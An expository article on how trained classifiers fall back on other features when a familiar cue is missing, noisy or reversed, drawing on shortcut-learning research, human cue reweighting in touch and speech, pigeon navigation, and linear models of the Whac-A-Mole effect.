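# Predicting which features a trained model relies on when familiar cues disappear

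## Cues, features and what it means to fall back on one

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. The examples usually have several properties that would each lead to the right label. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a classifier that detects grass will label them nearly as well as one that detects cows. Testing both on a photograph of a cow on a beach, with no grass, would reveal the difference. Machine-learning researchers study such cases under the names "shortcut learning" and "spurious correlation". One aim is to predict what a trained model will do when a property it has relied on is missing.

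A *cue* is a property of the input that carries information about the right answer, such as an object's colour or the pitch of a voice. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents internally and can use in its decision. Some cues never become features. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) further trained a robot controller on camera frames that all carried a visual tag identifying the task. The controller never learned to use the tag, because it could already fit the data using the written instructions. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

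### The two-by-two grid

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to separate computer code from ordinary prose. By accident, all the code in the training data has Spanish comments and variable names, and all the prose is in English. The developer then gives the classifier English code and Spanish prose.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | in training, labelled "code" | never in training |
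| **English** | never in training | in training, labelled "prose" |

A rule fits the training data if it gets the two filled cells right, which leaves four ways to complete the other two. The classifier can go by language, go by the presence of code, answer "code" in both empty cells, or answer "prose" in both. All four rules score perfectly in training and on the examples the developer set aside for testing, because those examples come from the same collection.

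A linear classifier with two features shows what the training data leaves undetermined. Let $L$ be +1 for Spanish and −1 for English, let $C$ be +1 for code and −1 for prose, and let the classifier answer "code" whenever the score $s = w_L L + w_C C + b$ is positive, where $w_L$ and $w_C$ are the weights on the two features and $b$ is a constant. Fitting the training data, which contains only Spanish code and English prose, requires only that $w_L + w_C > |b|$. The score is $w_L - w_C + b$ on Spanish prose and $w_C - w_L + b$ on English code, so the answers there depend on the difference between the weights, while training has constrained only their sum. Real networks are far more complicated, but their training data also leaves the answers on such inputs undetermined.

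A model's *reliance* on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature changes and the rest stay fixed. In the formula, switching the language but not the code changes the score by $2w_L$.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons always appeared at the top left or bottom right, and the stars were larger. Shape, number of white pixels or position alone was enough to solve the task. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the category.

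D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. They found underspecification in every application they examined, from image recognition to health records. Changing only an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, produced models that behaved differently outside the training data.

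When researchers trained a language model on Spanish code and English prose, it sorted by language, although sorting by code versus prose would have fit the training data equally well. The two features have the same *predictivity*, which is how often a feature agrees with the correct label in the training data, because both always agree with it. They may differ in *availability*, which is how easily a given learner can extract and use a feature, regardless of how predictive it is. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varied the two properties separately in artificial data and found that networks can prefer a more available feature over a more predictive one.

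### What makes a feature goal-relevant

The *goal-relevant feature*, which many papers call the core feature, defines the task the designers intended. A *proxy feature* goes with the right answer in training but does not define it. In the example, code is goal-relevant and language is a proxy only because the developer wanted a code detector. If the developer had wanted a language detector, the same files and labels would have produced the same classifier, but the two features would have swapped roles. Which solution counts as intended is, as Geirhos and colleagues put it, "in the eye of the beholder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same point about a standard set of bird photographs, in which waterbirds mostly appear over water. A designer who wants to classify habitats should treat the background as relevant and the bird as spurious.

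*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature statistically, as one that adds information about the answer beyond the core feature during training but adds none in deployment. D'Amour and colleagues recount a well-known medical case that fits this definition. Doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network learned to rely on the ink. The marks reflected a doctor's judgment, which might not have been recoverable from the image of the lesion alone, and they would be missing wherever the network had to make the diagnosis itself.

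The definition of a spurious feature does not fit the grid. Once we know that a training passage is code, its label is certain and its language adds no information, so language does not qualify as spurious, and neither would code if the roles were reversed. Where the definition does apply, someone must first specify the deployment data, which means saying what the model is for.

Researchers use several standards for calling a correlation spurious. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed the literature and found very few papers that defined spuriousness causally, as statisticians do. The papers objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or caused social harm. These standards can conflict. For example, a code detector that counts semicolons might work on new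 data from most programming languages, but its developer might still consider semicolons irrelevant to the task. Researchers can predict which feature a classifier will follow without choosing a standard, but they need one to call the result a failure.

### Three ways for a cue to vanish

Suppose the classifier relies on language. That cue can be absent, as in a code snippet with one-letter variable names and no comments, which is in neither Spanish nor English. It can be too noisy to read, as in a bad scan that garbles most of the letters. Or it can be legible but no longer go with the same answer as in training, as in Spanish prose. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) distinguishes this broken correlation from a shift where the cue takes a value that never occurred in training, as in a passage in Finnish.

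A *suppression test* removes or weakens one cue to see what the model can still do. A *conflict test* presents cues that point to different answers to see which one the model follows. The same model can produce very different results on the two tests. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) showed short clips to models that process both video and sound, and asked which category best described the sound. With the soundtrack silenced, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite still answered 59.2% of these questions correctly. With a soundtrack from an unrelated clip, its accuracy on questions about the sound fell to between 1% and 4%.

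Both accuracy figures are consistent with a model that answers from the picture. The picture of a church bell leads to the right answer when the clip is silent, but to the wrong one when a dog's bark is dubbed over it. A developer who knew only the accuracy on silent clips would have expected much higher accuracy on clips where the sound and picture conflict.

Conflict tests can mislead in the other direction. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may follow a cue in a conflict test because that cue is more conspicuous, even though the model depends heavily on something else in ordinary images.

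Noise should be tested separately, at several strengths, because damaging a cue is not the same as partly removing it. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) corrupted text, images and sound while keeping each interpretable to people. When the images were heavily corrupted, all 14 models did worse with mildly corrupted text than with heavily corrupted text. Perhaps the models kept relying on text that was still mostly intact and made more use of the picture once the text was badly corrupted, but the experiment does not establish the mechanism. Kang, Wu and colleagues also object to removing a channel altogether, because that changes the task and makes the input unlike the training data. A drop in accuracy then reflects both reliance on the missing cue and the unfamiliarity of the input.

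### Four outcomes

The *fallback* is the feature or default answer that determines the model's output when a previously dominant cue is absent or unreadable. A conflict test may not reveal the fallback, because the old cue is still readable and the model can keep following it. For the bare snippet of code, there are four possibilities.

**The classifier falls back on the goal-relevant feature.** It outputs "code" because of the syntax. In the formula above, removing the language cue sets $L$ to zero and leaves $w_C C + b$, so the code feature determines the output if $w_C$ is larger than $|b|$. A classifier can rely mostly on language and still meet this condition.

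**Another proxy takes over.** If the code samples were also shorter than the prose, the classifier may sort by length instead. The replacement can be a rule that the model does not follow on ordinary inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data: the string has equally many opening and closing brackets, or the brackets nest properly. On strings where these rules disagreed, most networks followed one or the other to some degree, but a small group used only the first symbol. That rule would have scored about 75% on the training data, and these networks scored at least 99%, so they cannot have been using it there. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the rule early in training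 and suppress it only on familiar inputs.

**The model gives a constant default.** Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, across eight datasets, outputs tend to drift towards one fixed value as inputs become less like the training data. This value is often close to the best answer a model could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer is the proportions of the categories in the training data. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker internal signals, so that the network's built-in constants determine the output. In the formula, $b$ would outweigh everything else. The pattern has exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network.

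**The model guesses.** Its answers vary from one input to the next, but with accidental details that have nothing to do with the label.

Accuracy alone is often not enough to distinguish these outcomes. If half the test passages are code, a classifier that always answers "prose" scores 50%, and so, on average, does one that guesses at random. Counting how often each classifier gives each answer shows the difference. A model can also score at chance without having fallen back on anything. The network trained on stars and moons could have kept sorting by position with full confidence and still scored at chance, because position no longer predicted the correct answer.

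*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes an agent that stays capable but pursues an unintended goal from one that loses the capability. A single system can fail in both ways. When one of the robot controllers that Xie and Alanwar tested received instructions that contradicted the layout of the scene, it carried out the instructed task in 28% of episodes. In 42%, it completed neither that task nor the one the layout suggested.

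### Frozen models and learners that keep updating

A model is frozen once training ends and its weights stay fixed. The weights then determine its fallback, so how it will respond to English code is settled before anyone shows it any. Some models add randomness when they produce an answer, and for these the weights determine the probability of each answer. Forecasting a frozen model's behaviour therefore means finding out something that is already true of it.

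A learner that keeps updating has no fixed fallback. If someone corrects the classifier each time it mislabels Spanish prose, it will rely less on language, and the fallback it showed on the first day may be gone by the second. A forecast for this learner has to account for its starting point, the feedback it will receive and how fast it adjusts.

*Reweighting* is a change in how much each cue counts towards a decision. People do it constantly as listening or viewing conditions change. A frozen model can do it too, because fixed weights can implement a rule that depends on the quality of the input, so reweighting after a shift doesn't prove that a model has learned anything new. Xie and Alanwar measured reweighting in six vision-language models, which take in images and text. The models shifted weight towards the more reliable cue, but only 11 to 82% as much as an ideal observer, a statistical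 benchmark that weights each cue by its reliability.

### Three moments of prediction

An *advance prediction* is a statement about how a model will behave under a shift, made before the model is tested under that shift. It can be made as early as before training, when only the data and the network's design are available. Predictivity is easy to calculate at this stage, but Hermann and colleagues show that it is not enough, and availability depends on the learner. Random seeds also limit what can be predicted. In the bracket experiment, networks with two or three layers learned either rule depending on their settings and seed, so a prediction about a single network could only have been a probability. Li and colleagues found only afterwards that single-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, but this result would support a fairly safe prediction about the next single-layer network of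 the same kind.

After training, researchers can test the model and inspect its internals. Li and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs different parts of its input, using only ordinary strings on which the two rules agreed. Some networks had attention components that tracked whether the nesting was correct, and these networks usually followed the nesting rule when the two rules gave different answers. The attention pattern helped predict this behavior even where it did not cause it. In some networks, disabling the pattern made the nesting rule stronger.

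The latest point at which to make a prediction is after testing the model on a few shifted examples. A frozen classifier's outputs on ten passages of Spanish prose will probably show how it will handle the next thousand. This is no longer an advance prediction for that shift, and it carries over to other shifts only if the model behaves the same way there. One robot policy in Xie and Alanwar's study behaved differently in the two kinds of scene it had trained on. It carried out the instructed task in 98% of trials where only the instruction identified the task, but in 0% where the layout had identified the task during training and the instruction now contradicted it.

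## How people and animals shift weight between cues

People and animals often lose a cue they normally depend on, and they usually manage without it. Psychologists can sometimes predict how much weight will shift to the remaining cues, using only measurements of each cue on its own.

### Weighting cues by their reliability

Suppose someone judges the height of an object by looking at it and by feeling it. Repeated judgments from either sense scatter around the true height. The variance of that scatter, which is the square of its standard deviation $\sigma$, measures how noisy the sense is. If both senses are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the most precise combined estimate is a weighted average in which each weight is proportional to one over the variance:

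$$\hat S = w_1 \hat S_1 + w_2 \hat S_2, \qquad w_1 = \frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad w_2 = 1 - w_1$$

If two cues have standard deviations of 1 and 2, their inverse variances are 1 and 1/4, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the first standard deviation rises to 4, its inverse variance drops to 1/16 and the weights become 0.2 and 0.8. As the first cue gets noisier still, its weight approaches zero and the second cue's weight approaches one, so the rule also covers the case where the first cue is removed completely.

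Ernst (2006) describes two advantages of redundant cues. One estimate can substitute for another that is missing or degraded, and the combined estimate can be more reliable than either alone. The variance of the combined estimate is $\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$. For standard deviations of 1 and 2, this is 0.8, compared with 1 for the better cue alone.

The classic test of this rule, from 2002, used a virtual ridge about 55 mm high. Four people viewed it through stereo glasses while two robotic devices pushed back against the thumb and index finger to simulate its edges. The experimenters measured each person's threshold, the smallest difference in height they could detect, with one sense alone. The threshold for touch was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. For sight, it rose from 4% to 20% as the experimenters scattered the dots that made up the image. The thresholds are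 proportional to the standard deviations, so the formula gives sight a weight of about 0.82 with the clean image and 0.15 with the noisiest.

People then looked at and felt the ridge at the same time, and the experimenters made the two heights differ by up to 6 mm. If a ridge that looked 58 mm tall and felt 52 mm tall seemed to match an ordinary ridge of 57 mm, sight had a weight of 5/6. Across the four noise levels, the measured weights and the precision of the combined judgments were close to the predicted values. This comes close to an advance prediction, because the experimenters did not use the combined judgments to set the predicted weights, but they collected half of the single-sense measurements after those judgments.

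The noise level changed at random from trial to trial and nobody received feedback, so people must have adjusted their weights within the one second that each ridge was present, without learning from mistakes. None of them noticed that sight and touch disagreed.

The conflicts were small, at most 11% of the height. When two senses disagree by much more, people may ignore one of them, and the variances alone no longer determine the weights. Location may also matter. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) point out that the nearly optimal results came from experiments in which the seen and felt objects were in the same place.

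Degrading a cue shifts weights in speech as well. In *Phonetic category activation drives dimension-based adaptive tuning in speech perception*, Wu and Holt (2018) asked 25 listeners to label 49 versions of a word as "set" or "sat". The versions varied in the vowel's duration and its spectral quality, the pattern of frequencies that gives a vowel its character. In clear speech, spectral quality had a weight of 0.85 and duration 0.15. When Wu and Holt replaced fine detail in the frequencies with bands of noise but preserved duration, the same listeners gave spectral quality a weight of 0.35 and duration 0.65. The researchers had predicted the direction of the shift, but predicting its size from the formula would have required measuring separately how noisy each cue was.

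### An accent that reverses a correlation

A perceiver can see that an image is noisy and immediately judge how reliable it is. If a cue stays clear but its relation to the right answer changes, the perceiver can discover the change only through experience. Kaori Idemaru and Lori Holt created such a case in 2011 with the words "beer" and "pier".

English speakers distinguish "b" from "p" partly by voice onset time, the delay between opening the lips and the start of vibration in the vocal folds. The delay is longer for "p", and the pitch at the start of the following vowel also tends to be higher. Listeners rely mainly on the delay and use pitch as a secondary cue.

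Listeners in the experiment heard three blocks of synthesised words without a break and identified each word, with no feedback. Each block had 100 exposure words, whose delays made them unambiguous, and 20 test words with an ambiguous delay of 10 milliseconds. Half the test words had a low pitch of 230 Hz and half a high pitch of 290 Hz, so listeners could tell them apart only by pitch. In the first block's exposure words, long delays came with high pitch, as in ordinary American English. In the second block, every exposure word had a medium pitch, so pitch carried no information. In the third, long delays came with low pitch and short delays with high pitch, creating an artificial accent.

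In the first two blocks, listeners answered "pier" much more often for high-pitched test words than for low-pitched ones. After the accent was introduced, that difference shrank sharply but did not reverse, which suggests that listeners relied much less on pitch but did not learn the accent's reversed pattern. Researchers call this kind of adjustment dimension-based statistical learning, because listeners pick up statistical relations between dimensions of sound such as pitch and delay.

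*Bears don't always mess with beers* (Murphy, Nozari and Holt, 2025) reports data from 92 people who listened to eight unambiguous words before labelling each ambiguous one. Its model coefficients imply that, after ordinary speech, raising the pitch from 230 to 310 Hz multiplied the odds of hearing "pier" by about 50. After the accent, the same change multiplied the odds by about 0.7, which is almost no effect and, if anything, a slightly reversed one.

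Listeners can begin to reweight cues within a few words. In the slides for *The time-course and nature of dimension-based statistical learning*, Idemaru, Holt and Kapatsinski describe an experiment that tracked the eye movements of 40 listeners as they heard accented words in stages of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 trials. Their gaze showed reweighting within 8 trials, although the effect tended to fade. For "beer" and "pier", the listeners' choice of which word to click changed only late in the experiment, so a test that recorded only those choices would have missed the early shift.

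The usual weights also return quickly. Wu and Holt recount an earlier experiment with "set" and "sat" in which listeners gave duration less weight after hearing an accent that reversed the usual correlation between cues, then relied on it again once that correlation returned. The accent temporarily changed how they used duration but did not erase what they had learned over a lifetime of hearing English.

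Idemaru and Holt proposed that the main cue provides the feedback listeners need to learn without anyone correcting them. The listener identifies the word as "pier" from the delay, expects the high pitch that usually goes with it, and registers an error when the pitch is low. If so, the cue that identifies the word most clearly should keep its weight, and the other cue should lose some.

Wu and Holt tested this with 25 further listeners. Based on the weights from their first experiment, they predicted that a reversed accent would reduce the weight on duration in clear speech, where spectral quality dominates, and the weight on spectral quality in degraded speech, where duration dominates. In clear speech, duration affected the answers before the accent and had no detectable effect after it, as predicted. In degraded speech, spectral quality lost weight, but the effect was small and fell just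 short of statistical significance in one of two analyses. Duration also lost some weight there, which Wu and Holt had not predicted. They suggest that the two cues may have been too evenly matched for one to change the other's weight without losing weight itself.

Listeners can similarly learn to give less weight to sentence meaning. Bushong and Jaeger (2018) played listeners sounds ranging from "dent" to "tent" in sentences that favoured one word or the other. Listeners who often heard the sentence conflict with the sound came to rely less on the sentence, while their use of voice onset time, a cue that distinguishes "d" from "t", changed little.

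### How far the learning spreads

To predict how a listener will handle a new word, a researcher needs to know whether the accent has made the listener stop relying on pitch altogether, or only for this speaker, this consonant or this word.

Murphy and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which learning carried over to speakers whom the listeners had not heard with the accent. It also carried over, more weakly, from "beer" and "pier" to other words starting with the same consonants, such as "bear" and "pear". It did not carry over to "deer" and "tear", even though delay and pitch separate those words in much the same way. So the learning seemed to be tied to particular consonants, and listeners had not simply started relying less on pitch in general.

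Those findings suggest that hearing "bear" and "pear" with the accent should change how people hear "beer" and "pier", but hearing "deer" and "tear" with it should not. Murphy and colleagues tested both predictions using passive listening, with 30 trials of ordinary speech and then 30 of accented speech in each condition. Neither accented pair changed how people labelled "beer" and "pier", so only the prediction about "deer" and "tear" was correct.

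In a second experiment, listeners heard the same accent, again passively, but could choose among all four words in the test: "beer", "pier", "bear" and "pear". This time, what they learned from "bear" and "pear" carried over to "beer" and "pier". Whether learning spread to a new word therefore depended partly on which answers were available during the test. Listeners also imitated the accent slightly when they repeated words they had heard in it, but not when they repeated other words, even in the second experiment, where their perception of those words had changed.

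In *What do you learn from a single cue?*, Kapatsinski, Bramlett and Idemaru (2024) asked when experience with one unreliable value of a cue makes people distrust the whole dimension. Listeners heard words with a single voice onset time, such as 45 milliseconds, which an English speaker would normally expect to be "p". They received feedback that the speaker had meant "b" half the time and "p" the other half.

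Listeners gave the whole dimension of voice onset time less weight only when the even split was surprising for that particular delay and some other dimension predicted the feedback. When nothing else predicted the feedback, listeners connected that one delay more strongly with the surprising answer but kept using voice onset time as before. Kapatsinski and colleagues conclude that people shift attention away from a dimension only when there is evidence that doing so would improve their predictions.

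In the eye-tracking experiment, Idemaru and colleagues found that reweighting could be confined to the part of the range on which listeners had trained. They suggested that listeners may not be learning about whole dimensions. A single weight for "pitch" or "delay" may then be too coarse to predict how a listener will respond to a sound from another part of the range.

### Three explanations and a test

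Several theories could explain why listeners give pitch less weight after hearing the accent. *Modeling cue re-weighting in dimension-based statistical learning* (Lu and Xie, 2024) implements three of them as computer models and compares the results with the 2011 data. Lu and Xie estimated listeners' prior knowledge from more than 11,000 words recorded by 96 American speakers, then gave each model the same sequence of sounds that the listeners had heard.

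The simplest theory is cue normalisation. A listener estimates the speaker's average pitch and judges each word relative to it, without changing their idea of what "b" and "p" sound like. This theory could not have explained the result with any settings, because the average pitch was 260 Hz in all three blocks. The model therefore had nothing to adjust and gave the same answers in each block.

Under the ideal adaptor theory, a listener represents each consonant as a cloud of likely combinations of delay and pitch, and updates the cloud using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. After $N$ examples with average $\bar x$, the estimated centre of the cloud moves from $\mu$ to

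$$\mu' = \frac{\kappa\mu + N\bar x}{\kappa + N}$$

where $\kappa$ is how many examples the listener's earlier experience counts for. After 50 examples, a listener with $\kappa = 16$ has moved 76% of the way to the new average, and one with $\kappa = 256$ only 16%. The model stores no cue weights. Pitch matters less when the clouds for "b" and "p" come to overlap more along the pitch dimension.

The third theory, error-driven learning, does store a weight for each cue and corrects it after every mistake. It goes back to a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to explain how animals learn that a signal predicts food or a shock. In their rule, the change in the strength $V_i$ of signal $i$ is

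$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the outcome, the sum covers all the signals present, $\alpha_i$ is how noticeable signal $i$ is, and $\beta$ is a learning rate for the outcome. All the signals share one error, the difference between the outcome and their combined prediction. Rescorla and Wagner explained learning to tell stimuli apart by the size of this error, whereas earlier theorists had explained it by changes in attention.

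Because cues that appear together share one error, a shortcut can limit how much an animal learns about the other cues. Suppose a light and a tone always come together before food worth 1, both start with a strength of 0, and the light is three times as noticeable. Learning stops when their strengths add up to 1, which leaves the light at 0.75 and the tone at 0.25. Both predict the food perfectly, but an animal that later hears only the tone will expect little food. If the animal had first learned about the light alone, until its strength reached 1, there would be no error left when the tone was added, and the tone would gain no strength.

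The rule can also weaken a signal that food has always followed. If the light and the tone each predict food worth 1 on their own, together they predict 2. When food worth only 1 follows the pair, the error is −1 and both strengths fall. Animals do respond less to each signal after this training, even though they have received more rewards than animals that did not get it.

In Lu and Xie's version, which they took from earlier work on speech, each consonant has a weight for voice onset time and one for pitch. Multiplying each weight by the value $C$ of its cue gives the consonant's activation:

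$$a_t = w_{t,\mathrm{VOT}}\,C_{\mathrm{VOT}} + w_{t,\mathrm{pitch}}\,C_{\mathrm{pitch}}$$

After each word, both weights change by the same amount:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + r\,(y - a_t)$$

where $r$ is the learning rate and $y$ is 1 for the consonant that occurred and 0 for the other. The listeners had received no feedback, so Lu and Xie assumed, in line with the teacher hypothesis, that the voice onset time told them which consonant had occurred.

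One version of each model was reset at the start of every block to a lifetime's knowledge of English, while the other carried over what it had learned in earlier blocks.

| | Block with uninformative pitch | Block with reversed accent |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners | High pitch still favours "pier" | Pitch matters much less |
| Cue normalisation | No change | No change |
| Error-driven, starting afresh | Pitch has no effect | Effect of pitch reverses |
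| Error-driven, carrying over | High pitch still favours "pier" | Pitch matters less |
| Ideal adaptor, starting afresh | Matches listeners only if learning is slow | Pitch matters less if learning is slow, reverses if fast |
| Ideal adaptor, carrying over | High pitch still favours "pier" | Pitch matters less |

Both kinds of learning reproduced the overall pattern when they carried over earlier experience. The error-driven model underestimated the effect of pitch at every learning rate. The ideal adaptor came closest to the listeners' answers with $\kappa = 16$, the fastest learning that Lu and Xie report. They take this to mean that listeners were ready to set aside long-term knowledge within a few trials. Second-language learning seems very different, since Japanese speakers can struggle for months or years to use the cue that separates English "r" from "l". Lu and Xie suggest that people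 may adapt more readily to obviously artificial speech, but they leave the question open.

These were reconstructions of a known result, and two models with different internal workings fitted it. An experiment is more informative when competing theories predict different results in advance. Harmon, Idemaru and Kapatsinski (2019) ran such an experiment in *Learning Mechanisms in Cue Weighting*, comparing error-driven learning with reinforcement learning, in which a learner adjusts according to how successful its responses are. In their simulations, the error-driven Rescorla–Wagner rule reduced the weight on a cue as soon as the cue stopped being informative. Reinforcement learning reduced it only when there was positive evidence that another cue was informative. Listeners behaved as reinforcement learning predicted.

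The 2011 experiment could not distinguish these two possibilities, because voice onset time always identified the word and so gave listeners a good alternative to pitch. The finding by Harmon and colleagues agrees with the later result from Kapatsinski and colleagues, in which a whole dimension lost weight only if another one predicted the feedback. The feedback also had to be surprising, so error still seems to play a part in learning.

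### Pigeons without the sun

Homing pigeons sometimes lose a familiar cue entirely, whereas noise and accents leave it in place. On clear days the birds use the sun as a compass, but experienced ones can also find their way home under heavy cloud, so they must use another cue.

In 1971 the biologist William Keeton tested whether homing pigeons use the Earth's magnetic field to find their way. He attached small magnets to some pigeons and brass bars to others, then released them away from home. On sunny days, experienced birds in both groups generally set off in the right direction. Under full cloud, the birds with brass bars still did, but those with magnets often scattered. The magnets seemed to matter only when the sun was hidden. Someone who had run the experiment only in sunshine would have concluded that experienced pigeons didn't use the magnetic field.

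Later results were mixed. In 1974 Charles Walcott and Robert Green fitted pigeons with small coils that produced a magnetic field around the head. Under cloud, reversing the current could send birds away from home instead of towards it, which is hard to explain unless they were using the field as a compass. But when Bruce Moore analysed Keeton's follow-up releases in 1988, he did not find the clear effect described in the original report. Pigeons certainly have a fallback for the sun, but it is less certain how far that fallback is magnetic and whether it is the same for every bird and release site.

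### What carries over to trained models

Inverse-variance weighting describes what an ideal perceiver would do, but a trained network doesn't necessarily do it. Suppose a developer trains a simple model to estimate a widely varying quantity from two noisy cues with standard deviations of 1 and 2. If the model can only learn one fixed weight per cue, it will settle close to 0.8 and 0.2. If the model is then frozen and the first cue's standard deviation rises to 4, the variance of the model's errors becomes $0.8^2 \times 16 + 0.2^2 \times 4 = 10.4$. A perceiver who swapped the weights would have a variance of 3.2. One who ignored the first cue would have a variance of 4, so the frozen model would do better if the first cue were removed and all the weight moved to the second.

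More varied training data would help only partly. If the first cue's standard deviation is 1 in half the examples and 4 in the rest, its average variance is 8.5, and the best fixed weights are 0.32 and 0.68. The errors then have an average variance of 2.72. A model that adjusted its cue weights to the noise level of each example would reduce this to 2. Varied noise can therefore lead training to favour reweighting, provided that the input shows how noisy the cue is. If the noise is constant, a model that can reweight will score the same as one that cannot.

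A network of neurons can weight cues by their reliability without calculating variances. For example, one group of neurons might respond to the height of a ridge as seen and another to its height as felt, with each neuron preferring a particular height. The noisier the image, the broader the peak of activity in the visual group. Multiplying the two groups' activity at each height gives a combined peak that lies closer to the sharper of the two original peaks, so the weight on each cue changes with the input even though the circuit stays the same.

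Ordinary neural networks can also learn to weight cues by their reliability. In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma (2017) trained small networks on nine standard perceptual tasks, including cue combination. The reliability of the inputs varied from trial to trial, and the networks received feedback on their answers but no explicit information about how reliable each input was. They came close to the best possible performance, which requires giving a cue less weight when it is noisy.

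Such training shows what a network can learn, but a commercial model may be trained quite differently. The vision-language models that Xie and Alanwar tested all shifted weight between cues less than an ideal observer would. To predict what a particular model will do when a cue degrades, a developer would want to know whether the cue's quality varied during training and whether that variation was visible in the input.

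The accent experiments apply less directly to a frozen model, because the listeners kept learning. Otherwise, the code classifier given Spanish prose is in a similar position to a listener hearing the accent, since both cues are clear but no longer go together. If the classifier does keep learning, the result from Kapatsinski and colleagues suggests checking whether another cue predicts the label better than language does. People kept using an unreliable dimension when nothing else predicted the answer, but this doesn't show whether networks do the same.

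The Rescorla–Wagner rule is more closely connected to networks, at least during training. If the correction to each weight is also multiplied by the value of its cue, the rule becomes gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, applied to the squared error of a linear model. As in the example of the light and the tone, a feature that is easy to use can then remove most of the error and leave an equally predictive one with little weight. Researchers have drawn on the rule to model which goal a maze agent will pursue, and others have studied whether a cue's precision early in training has lasting effects. Deep networks also learn the features themselves, so the strengths in the formula describe only part of what changes.

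In the perception experiments, the researchers built the ridge and the words, so they knew which cues were available and could measure each one separately. Photographs and pages of text don't come with a list of cues. A developer who hasn't noticed that the code samples are shorter than the prose has no reason to measure how well length predicts the label, and so will leave length out of a forecast of what the classifier falls back on.

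## What mathematical models predict when a cue is removed

Reducing a model's reliance on one cue can increase the errors that another cue causes. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, showed this with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures. Each picture shows a car against a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the car in 95% of the training pictures, so city cars usually appear in places like alleys and country cars in places like forest roads. The object also matches the car in 95% of them, independently of the background, with fire hydrants typical for city cars and cows for country cars. Both cues are wrong in only 0.25% of the 8,000 training pictures, or about 20.

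A standard image network trained on these pictures scored 97.6% on new ones with the same mix of cues. The researchers then trained it on subsamples in which one of the two cues was no longer correlated with the label. The table gives the percentage-point change in each network's accuracy from the usual mix of cues to misleading cues.

| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
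|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background balanced | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object balanced | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

Balancing either cue fixed the problem with that cue but made the problem with the other much worse. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tried four methods on each cue separately, and the gap for the untreated cue widened in all eight cases. They named the effect after the arcade game Whac-A-Mole. However, accuracy on pictures where both cues were misleading improved in all eight cases, so the methods did some good overall.

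The evidence from natural photographs is more limited. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture cut one network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. When the researchers retrained the network's last layer on pictures with altered textures, its reliance on texture fell, but the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 percentage points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

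### Adding up the evidence

Li, Evtimov and colleagues called for a theory of the effect. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, supplies one for a simple linear classifier. There are two equally common labels, one goal-relevant feature and any number of proxies. Each feature agrees with the label in a proportion $p$ of the training examples. Once the label is fixed, whether one feature agrees has no bearing on whether another does. The *salience* of a feature is

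$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds that the feature is right. Odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add. With enough data, logistic regression, the standard linear method for estimating the probability of a label, learns weights that reproduce this sum. If the goal-relevant feature points to the right answer, the total in favour of that answer is

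$$M = s_{\text{goal}} + \sum_{\text{helpful proxies}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading proxies}} s_j$$

and the classifier is right exactly when $M$ is positive.

Suppose the body of the car agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the background and the object each agree 95% of the time. Their saliences are 2.20, 2.94 and 2.94. A developer then replaces the background at random in every training picture and keeps the label. The background now agrees with the label half the time, so its salience falls to $\ln 1 = 0$.

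| Misleading cues | Total with both proxies in use | Total with background neutralised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.08 | 5.14 |
| Background | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| Object | 2.20 | −0.74 |
| Both | −3.68 | −0.74 |

When only the object is misleading, the original classifier is right because the background cancels out the object, so the body of the car determines the answer. Without the background, the object outweighs the body, and the odds on the right answer fall from 9 to 1 in favour to 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. Favouring the object is sensible for the training data, where the object is right more often than the body when the two disagree, and is wrong only because the developer wanted a classifier of cars.

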